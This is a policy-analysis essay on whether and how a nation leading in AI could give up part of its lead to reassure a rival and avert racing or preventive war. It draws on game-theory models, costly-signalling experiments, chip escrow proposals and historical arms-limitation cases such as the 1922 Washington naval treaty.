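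Theft reduces a lead more steadily than sabotage does. If stolen and copied American work accounted for a third of China's pace, ending it would add about four months to the American lead over a year. But a rival that expects to steal the leader's models may see no need to sabotage them. Delaney lists this as a reason to expect less sabotage, although a rival with too few chips might not be able to make full use of what it stole. A leader that prevents theft therefore makes the coming shift in power larger and may raise the risk of attack. Of all the parts of acquiescence, a rival is also least likely to deliver a reduction in theft, because spying takes few resources and is hard to prove. The leader should probably concede little for a promise to stop stealing and rely on its own security.

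### Reckless racing

A rival that races recklessly might win, and it might also cause an accident that harms everyone. Abraham, Kavner and Moon include both dangers in a simple model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI, and it gets *A* while the other gets *B*. Each has a 50% chance of winning if they choose the same pace, but a country that keeps the baseline pace while the other accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added risk of catastrophe.

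When the other country holds back, a country that accelerates gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither did. If *c* is larger, holding back is stable as long as each expects the other to hold back, but mutual acceleration is also stable.

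Suppose that winning is worth 100 units and losing 20, that *x* is 30%, and that *c* is 10. The leader's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 60 | 34 |
| Leader accelerates | 66 | 50 |

The rival's restraint is worth 26 units to a leader that also holds back, but only 16 to one that accelerates. The difference is the loss from catastrophe, which the leader avoids only if both countries hold back. A leader that races ahead while asking its rival for restraint would therefore lose much of the benefit it was making concessions to get.

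Sharing can also remove the incentive to accelerate. In this example, accelerating gains a country 16 units and loses it 10, so both countries do it. If the winner gave 20 of its units to the loser, winning would be worth 80 and losing 40. The gain from accelerating would then fall to 8, less than the 10 units lost, so restraint would be stable. This works only if the rival believes it will get the 20 units, which is the original difficulty.

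Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives. If AGI is probably far off, and both sides do better in the meantime by holding back than by racing, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to race permanently if it does. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to carry it out. It also fails if neither side can detect cheating. Both points suggest that a leader should try to secure restraint early.

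Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker conclusion by starting with the race already under way and each side expecting the other to deploy AGI. Suppose that whoever deploys first has an 80% chance of winning 100 units and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses *D* units. Deploying first is worth 80 − 0.2*D*. Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.2*D*, because the leader suffers as much from the rival's catastrophe as from its own. The difference is 80 units however large *D* is, so even the risk of total ruin would not deter either side. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which competitors rationally deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that the region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

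This result depends on the rival deploying at the same risk whatever the leader does. If the rival would wait, the leader could take the time to make its system safe and gain the full 100 units. Waiting would then be worth 20 + 0.2*D* more than deploying at once, which is 40 units if *D* is 100 and 220 if *D* is 1,000. Fear of catastrophe may not produce restraint by itself, but the worse the catastrophe could be, the more the leader should be willing to give up in exchange for the rival's restraint.

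Tan proposes either making whoever deploys unsafe AGI liable for the damage or sharing enough of the prize that coming second is tolerable. Sharing is the more practical remedy between governments, because no court could readily impose liability on a dominant state. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds somewhat more room for cooperation, because accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment could give rivals a reason to support nonproliferation.

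### Whether a smaller lead is safer

Giving up part of a large lead probably makes a rival less likely to launch a preventive attack, because the rival fears the size of the coming shift in power. The effect on racing is less clear, because two countries that are almost level may both think they can win.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between a leader and a laggard, in which each country either races or pauses. Racing raises a country's chance of building superintelligence first, but if it wins that way there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts. Pausing removes the risk. The table below applies the paper's formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and a small advantage in capability greatly improves a country's chance of winning. The percentages are the leader's chance of winning if both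 countries make the same choice. The other numbers are the harm from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

| Stable outcome | Dead heat (50%) | Modest lead (75%) | Clear lead (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 2.9 | Below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, rival races | Never | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | Never |
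| Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.9 | Above 3.6 |

Suppose both governments think a catastrophe would be twice as bad as winning would be good. Then the least safe choice for a state with a clear lead is to give up only part of it. If it keeps the whole lead, it pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the rival races to catch up. If it gives up enough to be left with a modest lead, pausing would make it too likely to lose, so both race. If it gives up the whole lead, both might pause, but only if they trust each other.

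If a catastrophe were instead five times as bad, both countries would pause under a clear or modest lead, without needing to trust each other. Removing the lead altogether would make a mutual race possible again. Shrinking the lead can therefore help or harm, depending on how much the two governments fear losing control of AI, and a leader has no good way to measure its rival's fear. The model leaves out sabotage and war, and it includes no option between racing and pausing completely, so a leader can't use its thresholds to decide how many months to concede. It still gives strong reason not to assume that every month given up makes the race calmer.

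A narrow lead is also hard to see. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI capability like planes or missiles, so two countries could each enter a war expecting to win. Even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

Slowing down might prolong this uncertainty. In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in effect that the danger is speed, because competitors are already cutting corners on safety. Brundage's argument is stronger as long as companies can't show that their systems are safe at the current pace. But Kreps's point about openness matters for concessions, because a leader that slows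 down in secret gives up some of its lead without making anyone less afraid.

The leader itself is also a danger. Burdette and Demelash found that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A leader that has given up several months of its lead and then sees its rival closing the rest of the gap could be tempted to attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises give a hint of how officials might react. Participants who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, one that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025).

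The rival therefore has reason to fear catching up, and it may value a promise that the leader will not attack as much as it values extra months. The leader should stop conceding well before the point at which it would panic. Estimates of the American lead vary so widely that this point could be closer than it appears.

### The Washington naval conference

In 1921 the United States offered to give up a naval lead it did not yet have. Congress had approved an enormous naval programme in 1916, and 15 capital ships (the battleships and battlecruisers that then decided naval power) were under construction. Once complete, they would probably have given the United States the world's strongest battle fleet. Britain was heavily in debt after the First World War, and Japan was spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy.

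Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November by offering to scrap all 15 ships, on which the United States had already spent about $330 million, and 15 older battleships. He then named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return.

| | Capital ships Hughes proposed to scrap, built or under construction | Capital-ship tonnage allowed by the treaty | Ratio |
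|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 19 | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 17 | 315,000 | 3 |

The five powers signed the treaty in February 1922, which limited France and Italy to 175,000 tons each. They also agreed to stop building capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. Japan had insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a new battleship on Hughes's list, so the United States completed two of its 15 ships and Britain built two new ones. The Americans turned two more hulls into aircraft carriers and gave up the remaining 11 ships.

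In return, the United States secured naval equality with Britain without having to outbuild it, and Japan agreed to limit its fleet to three-fifths the size of the American one. Britain also ended its alliance with Japan, which American planners had feared might one day force them to fight both navies. In a separate treaty, nine countries promised to respect China's independence and keep its trade open to all.

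Japan's delegates had asked for 70% of the American tonnage. American codebreakers were reading their instructions, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to, and he held firm. Few leaders will ever know so exactly the least a rival will accept. Japan agreed to 60%, and in exchange the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific possessions, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong.

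The sacrifice was also smaller than it looked. Many members of Congress did not want to pay to finish the ships, so Hughes was partly trading away a superiority that the United States might never have had. He could still bargain with it because the other governments could not be sure Congress would refuse the money, and they knew American industry could build the fleet. The United States kept that industry after scrapping the ships, so if Japan had broken the treaty, the Americans could have resumed building and finished in a few years. A leader in a fast AI race might not have that much time to respond.

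After the treaty, naval competition moved to cruisers and other ships whose numbers it did not limit. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers. The London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers but enraged a faction of Japanese officers who had never accepted the lower ratio. That November a nationalist shot Osachi Hamaguchi, the prime minister who had backed the treaty, and Hamaguchi died of his wounds the following year. In September 1931 the Japanese army began its conquest of Manchuria, despite Japan's promise to respect China's independence.

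Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. For much of the treaty period, the United States had chosen not to build up to its own limits.

Restraint on battleships had lasted almost 15 years, which would be long enough if the critical period for AI is as short as Amodei expects. The pledge on fortifications may have been the more harmful concession, since Japan captured Guam within days of entering the war in December 1941 and the Philippines within six months. But the harm it did is uncertain, because in 1939, more than two years after the pledge had lapsed, the House of Representatives refused to pay for improvements to Guam's harbour.

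## How large a sacrifice must be before a rival believes it

Codebreakers told Hughes the least that Japan would accept, but a state that leads in AI will probably have to estimate the smallest believable sacrifice by reasoning about what its rival fears. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) offers the most explicit way to do this, a model of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. Patell and Guest adapted the model from *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997), which examines how a state can show that it is willing to fight.

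The model is a game between a leader and a rival. The leader knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but the rival knows only the odds. The leader chooses a sacrifice of size *m*, which can be zero. The rival sees the sacrifice and then either attacks, which ends the game, or acquiesces. If it acquiesces, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it against the rival.

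Three other numbers matter. *V_D* is what an aggressive leader gains by using its dominance against the rival, *V_B* is what the rival then loses, and *c* is what a preventive war costs each side. With *V_D* at 100, *V_B* at 80 and *c* at 20, the payoffs before any sacrifice are:

| | Restrained leader | Aggressive leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival attacks | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Rival acquiesces, leader keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |
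| Rival acquiesces, leader abuses its dominance | 0 | 100 | −80 |

The rival weighs the certain loss from a war against the risk of waiting. If it sees a 25% chance that the leader will abuse its dominance, it expects to lose a quarter of 80, or 20, by waiting, which is the same as it would lose in a war. It attacks only if its estimate is above 25%, so the leader's sacrifice has to bring the estimate down to that level.

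### A penalty for breaking the promise

Suppose the leader arranges to lose *m* only if it breaks its promise. An aggressive leader that abuses its dominance then ends up with 100 − *m*, compared with 0 if it keeps its word. It keeps its word only if *m* is at least 100, or in general if

*m* ≥ *V_D*.

A penalty of 90 would leave it a profit of 10, so it would accept the penalty, wait until it was dominant, and pay.

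With a penalty of 100, the rival no longer needs to know which kind of leader it faces. Both kinds will accept the penalty if the alternative is war, and both will then keep the promise. A leader that keeps the promise never incurs the penalty, so a restrained leader can put a very large amount at risk and expect to lose none of it.

A penalty of that size has no obvious source. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists public policy statements and votes in international bodies among the ways a government can commit itself on AI. A government that broke these commitments would mainly damage its reputation. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained by it, and foreign governments might have no way to punish a dominant state. They call this the power shift problem. The penalty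 must deter the leader after it has become dominant, when a loss that looks heavy today may be light. They think some penalty would remain, because a country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but probably not enough to make a promise credible.

They also consider a leader so afraid of losing its advantage that it would rather fight now than become dominant and hold back. If such a leader expects to lose more by holding back than the 20 it would lose in a war, a penalty of at least 120 would distinguish it from a restrained leader, which would accept the penalty. The aggressive leader would refuse it and end up at war. This is the only case in their model where a sacrifice reveals what kind of leader is making it.

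### A cost the leader pays either way

In this game, a leader cannot prove its sincerity by making a large sacrifice that it bears whatever it does later, because an aggressive leader has more reason to make that sacrifice than a restrained one does.

A restrained leader loses *m* if it makes a sacrifice of *m* and avoids a war, and loses 20 if it refuses and a war follows, so it will sacrifice up to 20. An aggressive leader that sacrifices *m* avoids the same war and then gains 100 from its dominance, so it will sacrifice up to 120.

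| Size of the unconditional cost | Would a restrained leader pay? | Would an aggressive leader pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Yes | Yes |
| 20 to 120 | No | Yes |
| Above 120 | No | No |

The restrained leader would not accept any sacrifice that the aggressive one would refuse. In the middle row, a leader willing to give up 60 to avoid an attack should worry the rival more than one that refuses. Spreading the sacrifice over future years makes no difference, since the leader still makes it whether or not it keeps its promise.

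The result depends on both kinds of leader fearing war about equally. If a restrained leader would lose 150 from a war and an aggressive one only 20, only the restrained leader would accept a sacrifice between 120 and 150, so a rival could tell them apart. But the restrained leader's extra fear of war would have to exceed the whole value of dominance, which seems unlikely when dominance is worth so much.

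A smaller sacrifice may be enough to convince real people. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) told 1,707 Americans that one country was threatening war over territory, and varied what the threat had cost that country. The participants rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already paid and never recovered | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
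| Paid in instalments whatever happens | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Paid only if the country backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Already paid, but recovered if it follows through | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

When the amount was low, only the refundable cost made a threat more believable. That is encouraging for a leader considering a deposit, but the wording may have mattered almost as much as the cost. The four "no cost" threats amount to the same threat, yet their scores differ by up to 1.34 points. When the amount was high, a refundable deposit did no better than a penalty for backing down.

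The experiment also tested threats, which unconditional costs should in theory make more credible than promises. A country that does not want to fight has little reason to bear such a cost to threaten war, but an aggressive leader has strong reason to bear one to promise peace. A high unconditional cost might still persuade a rival's public that a promise is sincere, but the rival's strategists would have years to realize that an aggressive leader might bear it too.

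### Whether the leader will stay restrained

A promise also has to outlast the people who make it. In what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem, a restrained leading state may turn aggressive before it becomes dominant, because new people take office or power changes those already there. No government has ever held that kind of power, so a rival has little evidence about how officials would behave with it and may assume the worst.

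Suppose the rival is certain that the leader is restrained today but sees a probability *p* that it will turn aggressive. Waiting costs the rival *p* × 80 on average and attacking costs it 20, so it holds back only if

*p* ≤ *c*/*V_B* = 20/80 = 0.25.

This limit is hard to meet over several years. If two presidential elections will take place before the United States becomes dominant, each can have at most about a 13% chance of producing an aggressive leader. Any doubt about the present leader reduces the risk of later change that a rival can tolerate. If the rival sees a 10% chance that the leader is already aggressive, it can tolerate only about a 17% chance that a restrained one will change.

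A record of restraint makes a state's assurances more believable, though perhaps not for long. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, asked Americans how they would respond to a demand from China in a hypothetical dispute. China promised to leave the United States alone if it met the demand. Respondents trusted this promise less when China was more powerful and more when China had shown restraint before. In the simplest comparison, the effect of past restraint was nearly twice as large as the effect of power.

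But a country's record partly reflects the actions of leaders who have left office. Cebul and colleagues recount that Muammar Gaddafi asked Washington more than once for assurances that it would not try to overthrow him, and that he received them before he dismantled Libya's nuclear programme in 2003. The American officials who gave the assurances may well have meant them, but eight years later, under a different president, the United States joined the military intervention against Gaddafi's government.

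In principle, a penalty of 100 would also restrain a leader that later turned aggressive. The 25% limit matters when the penalty is below 100, or when a later leader wants dominance more than anyone expected. For example, a successor who valued dominance at 150 would break the promise and accept the penalty.

### How doubt lowers the price

All of this assumes the leader will certainly become dominant if nobody attacks it. A real rival would have doubts, and Patell and Guest list three: whether AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten a rival's survival. If a rival puts the chance of each at 50%, given the ones before it, the risk of abuse is 50% × 50% × 50%, or 12.5%. The rival then loses 10 on average by waiting, half as much as it would lose in a war, so it will acquiesce without any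 sacrifice by the leader.

As the doubts fade, the leader has to make a sacrifice, but it can be well below 100 while some doubts remain. Suppose aggressive leaders' gains from dominance are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A penalty of 40 would then deter 40% of those leaders. The leader needs a penalty just large enough to reduce the remaining risk to 25%.

| Dominance is possible | This leader gets it | This leader is aggressive | Risk with no sacrifice | Smallest penalty that works |
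|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 0 |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| 100% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 37.5 |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75 |

A rival could move from the first row to the third very quickly. Rendall and colleagues see good reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. But they think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself very fast. Delaney's 70% estimate that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment also suggests that the doubts about preventive war may not last. A leader that needs no sacrifice today should probably still prepare one, since arranging a credible penalty may take years, and the rival could become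 alarmed much sooner.

Doubt also does much less to prevent attacks in which the rival would lose little. Suppose a sabotage campaign would stop the leader as surely as a war, but the rival would lose only 5. The rival would then tolerate a risk of only 5/80, or about 6%, so the 12.5% risk that was too low to justify a war would be more than enough to justify sabotage. If sabotage is the more likely danger, the leader may already need to make a sacrifice that the threat of war alone would not require.

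A rival may, however, gain something by waiting. In the model, a leader that keeps its promise only leaves the rival alone. If a restrained leader would also share benefits worth 20 to the rival, the highest risk at which the rival would wait rises from 25% to 40%. The promise to share then has some of the same effect as a penalty, even though the rival only half believes it. Patell and Guest recommend, for much the same reason, that American diplomats stress uses of AI that help everyone, such as eradicating diseases.

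The aggressive leader may also have less than 100 to gain. Delaney points out that a state could be strong enough to defeat any rival and still lose more than it gained from the victory. A confrontation with China could divert resources from very fast economic growth, end profitable trade and put American cities at some risk from surviving nuclear weapons. If those losses came to 30, *V_D* would be 70, and the penalty needed to deter the leader would also be 70. A rival with a secure nuclear force therefore needs a smaller sacrifice from the leader, and it can strengthen that force itself.

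### Giving up capability

The game assumes that an attack always stops the leader. A real attack might fail, and a rival that thought its attack had only an even chance of working would tolerate twice the risk before launching it. The game also assumes that the rival cannot race the leader or steal its technology, and that the two sides interact only once, so they cannot build trust gradually. Finally, it assumes that the rival sees exactly what the leader has given up, which would be hard to achieve with algorithms or secret data centres.

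For a state deciding how much of its lead to give up, the model's most important omission is that a sacrifice can weaken the leader. However large the sacrifice in the model, the leader still becomes dominant if the rival waits, and dominance is still worth 100. Patell and Guest do this deliberately, because they are asking how a state could be trusted with a decisive advantage, and they leave the question of how to prevent such an advantage to others. But giving up part of a lead makes dominance less likely and less complete, so it can reassure a rival even if the rival has learned nothing about the leader's intentions.

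Suppose the rival sees a 60% chance that an eight-month lead will turn into dominance and a 40% chance that a six-month lead will. It also thinks the leader is as likely to be aggressive as restrained. Giving up two months cuts the risk of abuse from 30% to 20%, which is low enough that the rival no longer attacks. The rival trusts the leader no more than before, because an aggressive leader might have made the same concession to avoid a war, but this matters less now that an aggressive leader could do less harm.

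Giving up capability also reduces the penalty needed to make the promise credible. If a smaller lead would leave the rival able to resist, so that an aggressive leader could gain only 60 from dominating it, a penalty of 60 would be enough. A leader that cannot find a penalty of 100 may be able to combine a smaller one with a smaller lead.

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) models two states that bargain over both territory and the resources that decide who would win a war. Each knows everything about the other, so neither needs to prove anything to the other. In the model, the states always avoid war, however large the coming shift in power, as long as they can trade those resources freely. The rising state hands over enough of them to make its later demands tolerable to the falling state. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) found fewer preventive wars in a laboratory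 bargaining game when the shift in power was smaller.

Some governments have behaved this way. Chadefaux describes how the Duc de Choiseul, an eighteenth-century French foreign minister, limited the rebuilding of the French navy to two-thirds of Britain's strength to avoid provoking an attack. In 1951, France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to place their coal and steel industries under a common authority. German industry could keep growing, and the authority's monitoring would give early warning if Germany began to rearm. This may be a better model for AI than Choiseul's naval limit, because a leading state would find it much easier to accept oversight of its chips than to stop using them.

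Chadefaux also explains why such bargains fail, and some of his reasons apply to AI more than others. One is that some capabilities cannot be divided, such as a state's first nuclear weapon. If a single breakthrough in automated AI research decided who became dominant, a leader might have to choose between keeping the whole advantage and losing it. This is not a serious problem if progress stays as steady as it has been since 2023.

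A state also cannot give back knowledge. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because knowledge produces power only when combined with material things. The argument is strong for AI, where the best algorithms are of limited use without chips. The leader could keep its discoveries and give up computing power, which is easier to count.

The most serious difficulty is that the same chips produce both power and wealth, so the leader may have to give up a lot of growth to become less threatening. In a version of the model where power and wealth come from the same source, war becomes possible if the rising state cares less about the future than the declining one. Chadefaux suggests that an impatient rising democracy facing a patient declining autocracy would be the most dangerous pairing, though he admits this is hard to test. The United States and China would roughly fit that description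 if the American lead in AI began to grow quickly.

New hardware might reduce what the leader has to give up. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose fitting AI chips with a processor that could let others verify what the chip has done and what it will do. A leader could then show that its chips were not training a particular kind of system while still using them for everything else. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years. They also warn that an AI system with no obviously threatening abilities could still contribute to research that produces new weapons. Until such hardware exists, a rival can be more confident about chips the leader no longer controls.

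### How much to place in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Patell and Guest consider it one of the more promising penalties because it doesn't depend on angry voters or on foreign governments keeping their power to punish. The deposit must be worth at least *V_D*, which is 100 in the example. If the rival attacks anyway, the leader in their model loses both the deposit and the cost of the war, 120 in all. A real leader would therefore want a clause returning the deposit if the rival struck first.

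The right size for the deposit seems hard to set. A deposit large enough to deter an aggressive leader may be politically impossible, while one that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, describes a medieval deposit that failed in a similar way. King Stephen of England granted John Marshal a truce and took his son William as a hostage. John used the truce to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. The deposit failed because John claimed he could replace William and Stephen could not bring himself to kill him.

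A deposit can remain large enough even as the leader grows richer. A leader ten times richer would care less about losing a trillion dollars, but also less about taking a trillion dollars' worth of trade or territory from a rival. The deposit becomes too small only if the gains from dominance grow faster than the deposit does. That might happen if dominance came to mean permanent security or control of resources that only advanced AI could reach. If *V_D* started at 100 and doubled every year, a deposit of 100 would cover only an eighth of it after three years.

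Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Artefacts would hold their value, but a leader bent on dominance seems very unlikely to abandon that goal to recover the Declaration of Independence. A rising deposit is more plausible, although the leader would have to keep adding to it while its reasons for doing so weakened.

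Their best candidate for the deposit is computing power. The leader could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its promise. The leader loses little while it keeps its promise, so the deposit can stay in place indefinitely. If the agreement fixed the share of the leader's chips held abroad, the deposit would grow with the leader's computing power. If computing power produced nearly all of the leader's wealth, and dominating its rival would add a fifth to that wealth, about a fifth of its chips would have to be abroad.

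American companies already have reasons to build data centres abroad, but when the United States was negotiating large chip deals with Gulf states, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that bad agreements could hand control of a strategic technology to countries that only partly share American interests. An escrow is meant to take some control away from the leader. The rival must trust the host country to seize the chips when there is good reason, and the leader must trust it not to seize them otherwise. Few countries would satisfy both governments, and a host that did might make demands of its own.

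A leader could instead pledge the source of its advantage. Patell and Guest describe a switch that would cut the power to crucial military data centres if credible evidence showed that their owner had launched a first strike. The penalty would grow with the value of the data centres, and no third party would have to dare to enforce it. But the leader could build new data centres without the switch, and an adversary could try to trigger the switch with false evidence. The more damage the switch would do, the more certain the leader would have to be that false evidence couldn't trigger it.

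A dominant leader might also take its deposit back by force. If it had a 50% chance of recovering the chips, a deposit of 100 would carry an expected penalty of only 50, so the leader would have to deposit 200 to be believed. It would help if the host were ready to destroy the chips at the first sign of an attack on the rival, because the leader would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

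The date of return matters as much as the amount. If the leader knows it will get everything back in five years, it can wait five years and then attack. A deposit repaid in stages has the same weakness, since the promise stops being credible once the remainder is worth less than dominance. Patell and Guest propose holding the deposit until well after the leader reaches some agreed level of AI, and using that time to negotiate a lasting settlement or let the rival catch up. If the rival's progress cut the value of dominance from 100 to 80 in the first year, the holder could safely return 20, but it could not safely return anything if the rival made no progress and the two sides reached no settlement.

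## Giving up the lead in steps

A leader could give up a little of its lead, watch what the rival does, and then decide whether to give up more. If the rival turns out to be hostile, the leader has lost only what it gave up in the first step. But the rival may learn very little from a small first step, and a fast AI race might not leave time for a second one.

### Why a convincing concession is dangerous

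A state can give up arms to show that it does not plan to attack, but those arms may also be protecting it. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argued that the actions that reveal a state's peaceful motives will often leave it more open to attack. In the earlier example of an eight-month American lead, the United States could spare two months if tasks overlapped. If China would believe in American restraint only after a concession of four months, that concession would leave the United States with a four-month lead, one month shorter than its defenders need and two months shorter than it wants for safety work.

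Montgomery's solution requires two conditions. Outsiders must be able to tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence, and neither kind may have much advantage over the other. If the weapons look alike, a state cannot give up its means of attack without weakening its defence. If attack has the advantage, a state that switches to defence puts itself in danger. If defence has a strong advantage, aggressive states buy defensive weapons too, so buying them does not show that a state is peaceful. A peaceful state would then have to make very large concessions to stand out.

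Montgomery illustrates the argument with three cases, including the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. A battleship could protect Britain's food imports or blockade Germany, and nobody could tell from the ship which it was for. In 1906 a new Liberal government in London cut the year's planned capital ships from four to three, partly to encourage an arms agreement. Germany kept building and in 1908 raised its own rate to four a year. Alarmed, Britain ordered eight in 1909. The British cuts were too small to show much about Britain's intentions, but it could not safely make larger ones because it imported so much of its food.

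Winston Churchill, who took charge of the British navy in 1911, later proposed a "naval holiday" in which neither Britain nor Germany would start new battleships for a year. According to the International Churchill Society (2015), the German ambassador reported that Churchill was entirely serious about the offer. But Britain would have kept its lead if both had paused, so even a sincere offer did little to make Germany safer.

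Nikita Khrushchev's troop cuts, the second case, were much larger. In January 1960 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut 1.2 million men from its armed forces of 3.6 million, explaining that firepower now mattered more than the number of soldiers. An American official could therefore read the cut as a way to save money while the Soviet Union built missiles. Even an aggressive Soviet government could have spared the soldiers, because nuclear weapons had made the country so hard to invade. Khrushchev suspended the cuts in 1961, during the Berlin crisis.

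Mikhail Gorbachev gave up forces that an attacker would have wanted to keep. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles abolished a whole class of weapons. It eliminated 2,692 missiles in three years (Brookings 2016), more than two-thirds of them Soviet. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced a cut of 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks. He also promised to withdraw six tank divisions from eastern Europe, along with river-crossing units, which are much more useful to an army that is advancing than to one holding its position. The cuts also loosened the Soviet hold on the region, where one communist government after another fell in 1989.

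AI looks more like the battleship than the river-crossing units. A model that finds software flaws for defenders to repair can also find them for attackers, so a leader that gives up general capability weakens both its attack and its defence. It could do better by giving up something used mainly for attack. For example, if it published the software flaws it had been keeping for its spies, it would lose some means of attack and improve everybody's defences, including its own.

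### A small step first

Gorbachev made his concessions over several years, which gave Western governments time to judge each one before the next. Kydd (2000) used that history to illustrate a general theory of how states can build trust. His model is a two-round game in which the players risk less in the first round than they might in the second.

In each round, both players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. A peaceful player likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile player would rather exploit one who cooperates. Each player knows its own character but only the odds of the other's. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out the game with these payoffs:

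| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Peaceful player defects | 1 | 0 |
| Hostile player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Hostile player defects | 2 | 0 |

If there were only one round, a peaceful player should cooperate only if it thought the other was at least as likely to be peaceful as hostile. At even odds, its expected payoff would be 0.5 whether it cooperated or defected. If it thought the other had only a one-in-three chance of being peaceful, it should defect, and two peaceful players who both believed this would get nothing.

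A first round can help the players cooperate. Here *t* is the chance that the other player is peaceful, and *α* is the ratio of first-round stakes to second-round stakes. If each player takes first-round cooperation as proof of peaceful intentions, cooperating in that round earns either kind of player an extra 2 in the second round when its partner is peaceful, for an average gain of 2*t*. A peaceful player gets this from mutual cooperation, and a hostile player gets it by betraying its partner.

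The two kinds of player pay different prices for that later gain. By cooperating in the first round, a hostile player loses *α* whoever it meets, because it either passes up a chance to exploit its partner or lets the partner exploit it. A peaceful player also loses *α* if it meets a hostile one, but it gains *α* if it meets another peaceful one. Its average cost is therefore only *α*(1 − 2*t*). With *t* at one in three, the results are:

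| First-round stakes (*α*) | Cost to a peaceful player of cooperating first | Cost to a hostile player | Later gain for either | Who would cooperate first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.67 | Both |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 | Only the peaceful player |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.67 | Neither |

When the stakes in the first round are very low, a hostile player cooperates so that it can cheat later, so cooperating doesn't show that a player is peaceful. (In the full solution, hostile players cooperate only some of the time, and peaceful ones sometimes risk the second round anyway.) When the stakes are very high, even a peaceful player is too afraid to go first. With stakes in between, only peaceful players cooperate, so they can recognise each other.

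A peaceful player's cost is always the smaller of the two, so some workable stakes exist however little the players trust each other. This is a strong reply to the claim that states can never learn one another's intentions. But the range shrinks fast as trust falls. The first stakes have to lie between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), which gives:

| Chance that the other player is peaceful | First-round stakes that work |
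|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.67 to 2 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.2 to 0.25 |

If a rival barely trusts the leader, the leader would need to set the value of its first step almost exactly right. Estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged from two weeks to eight months, so such a leader could do that only by luck.

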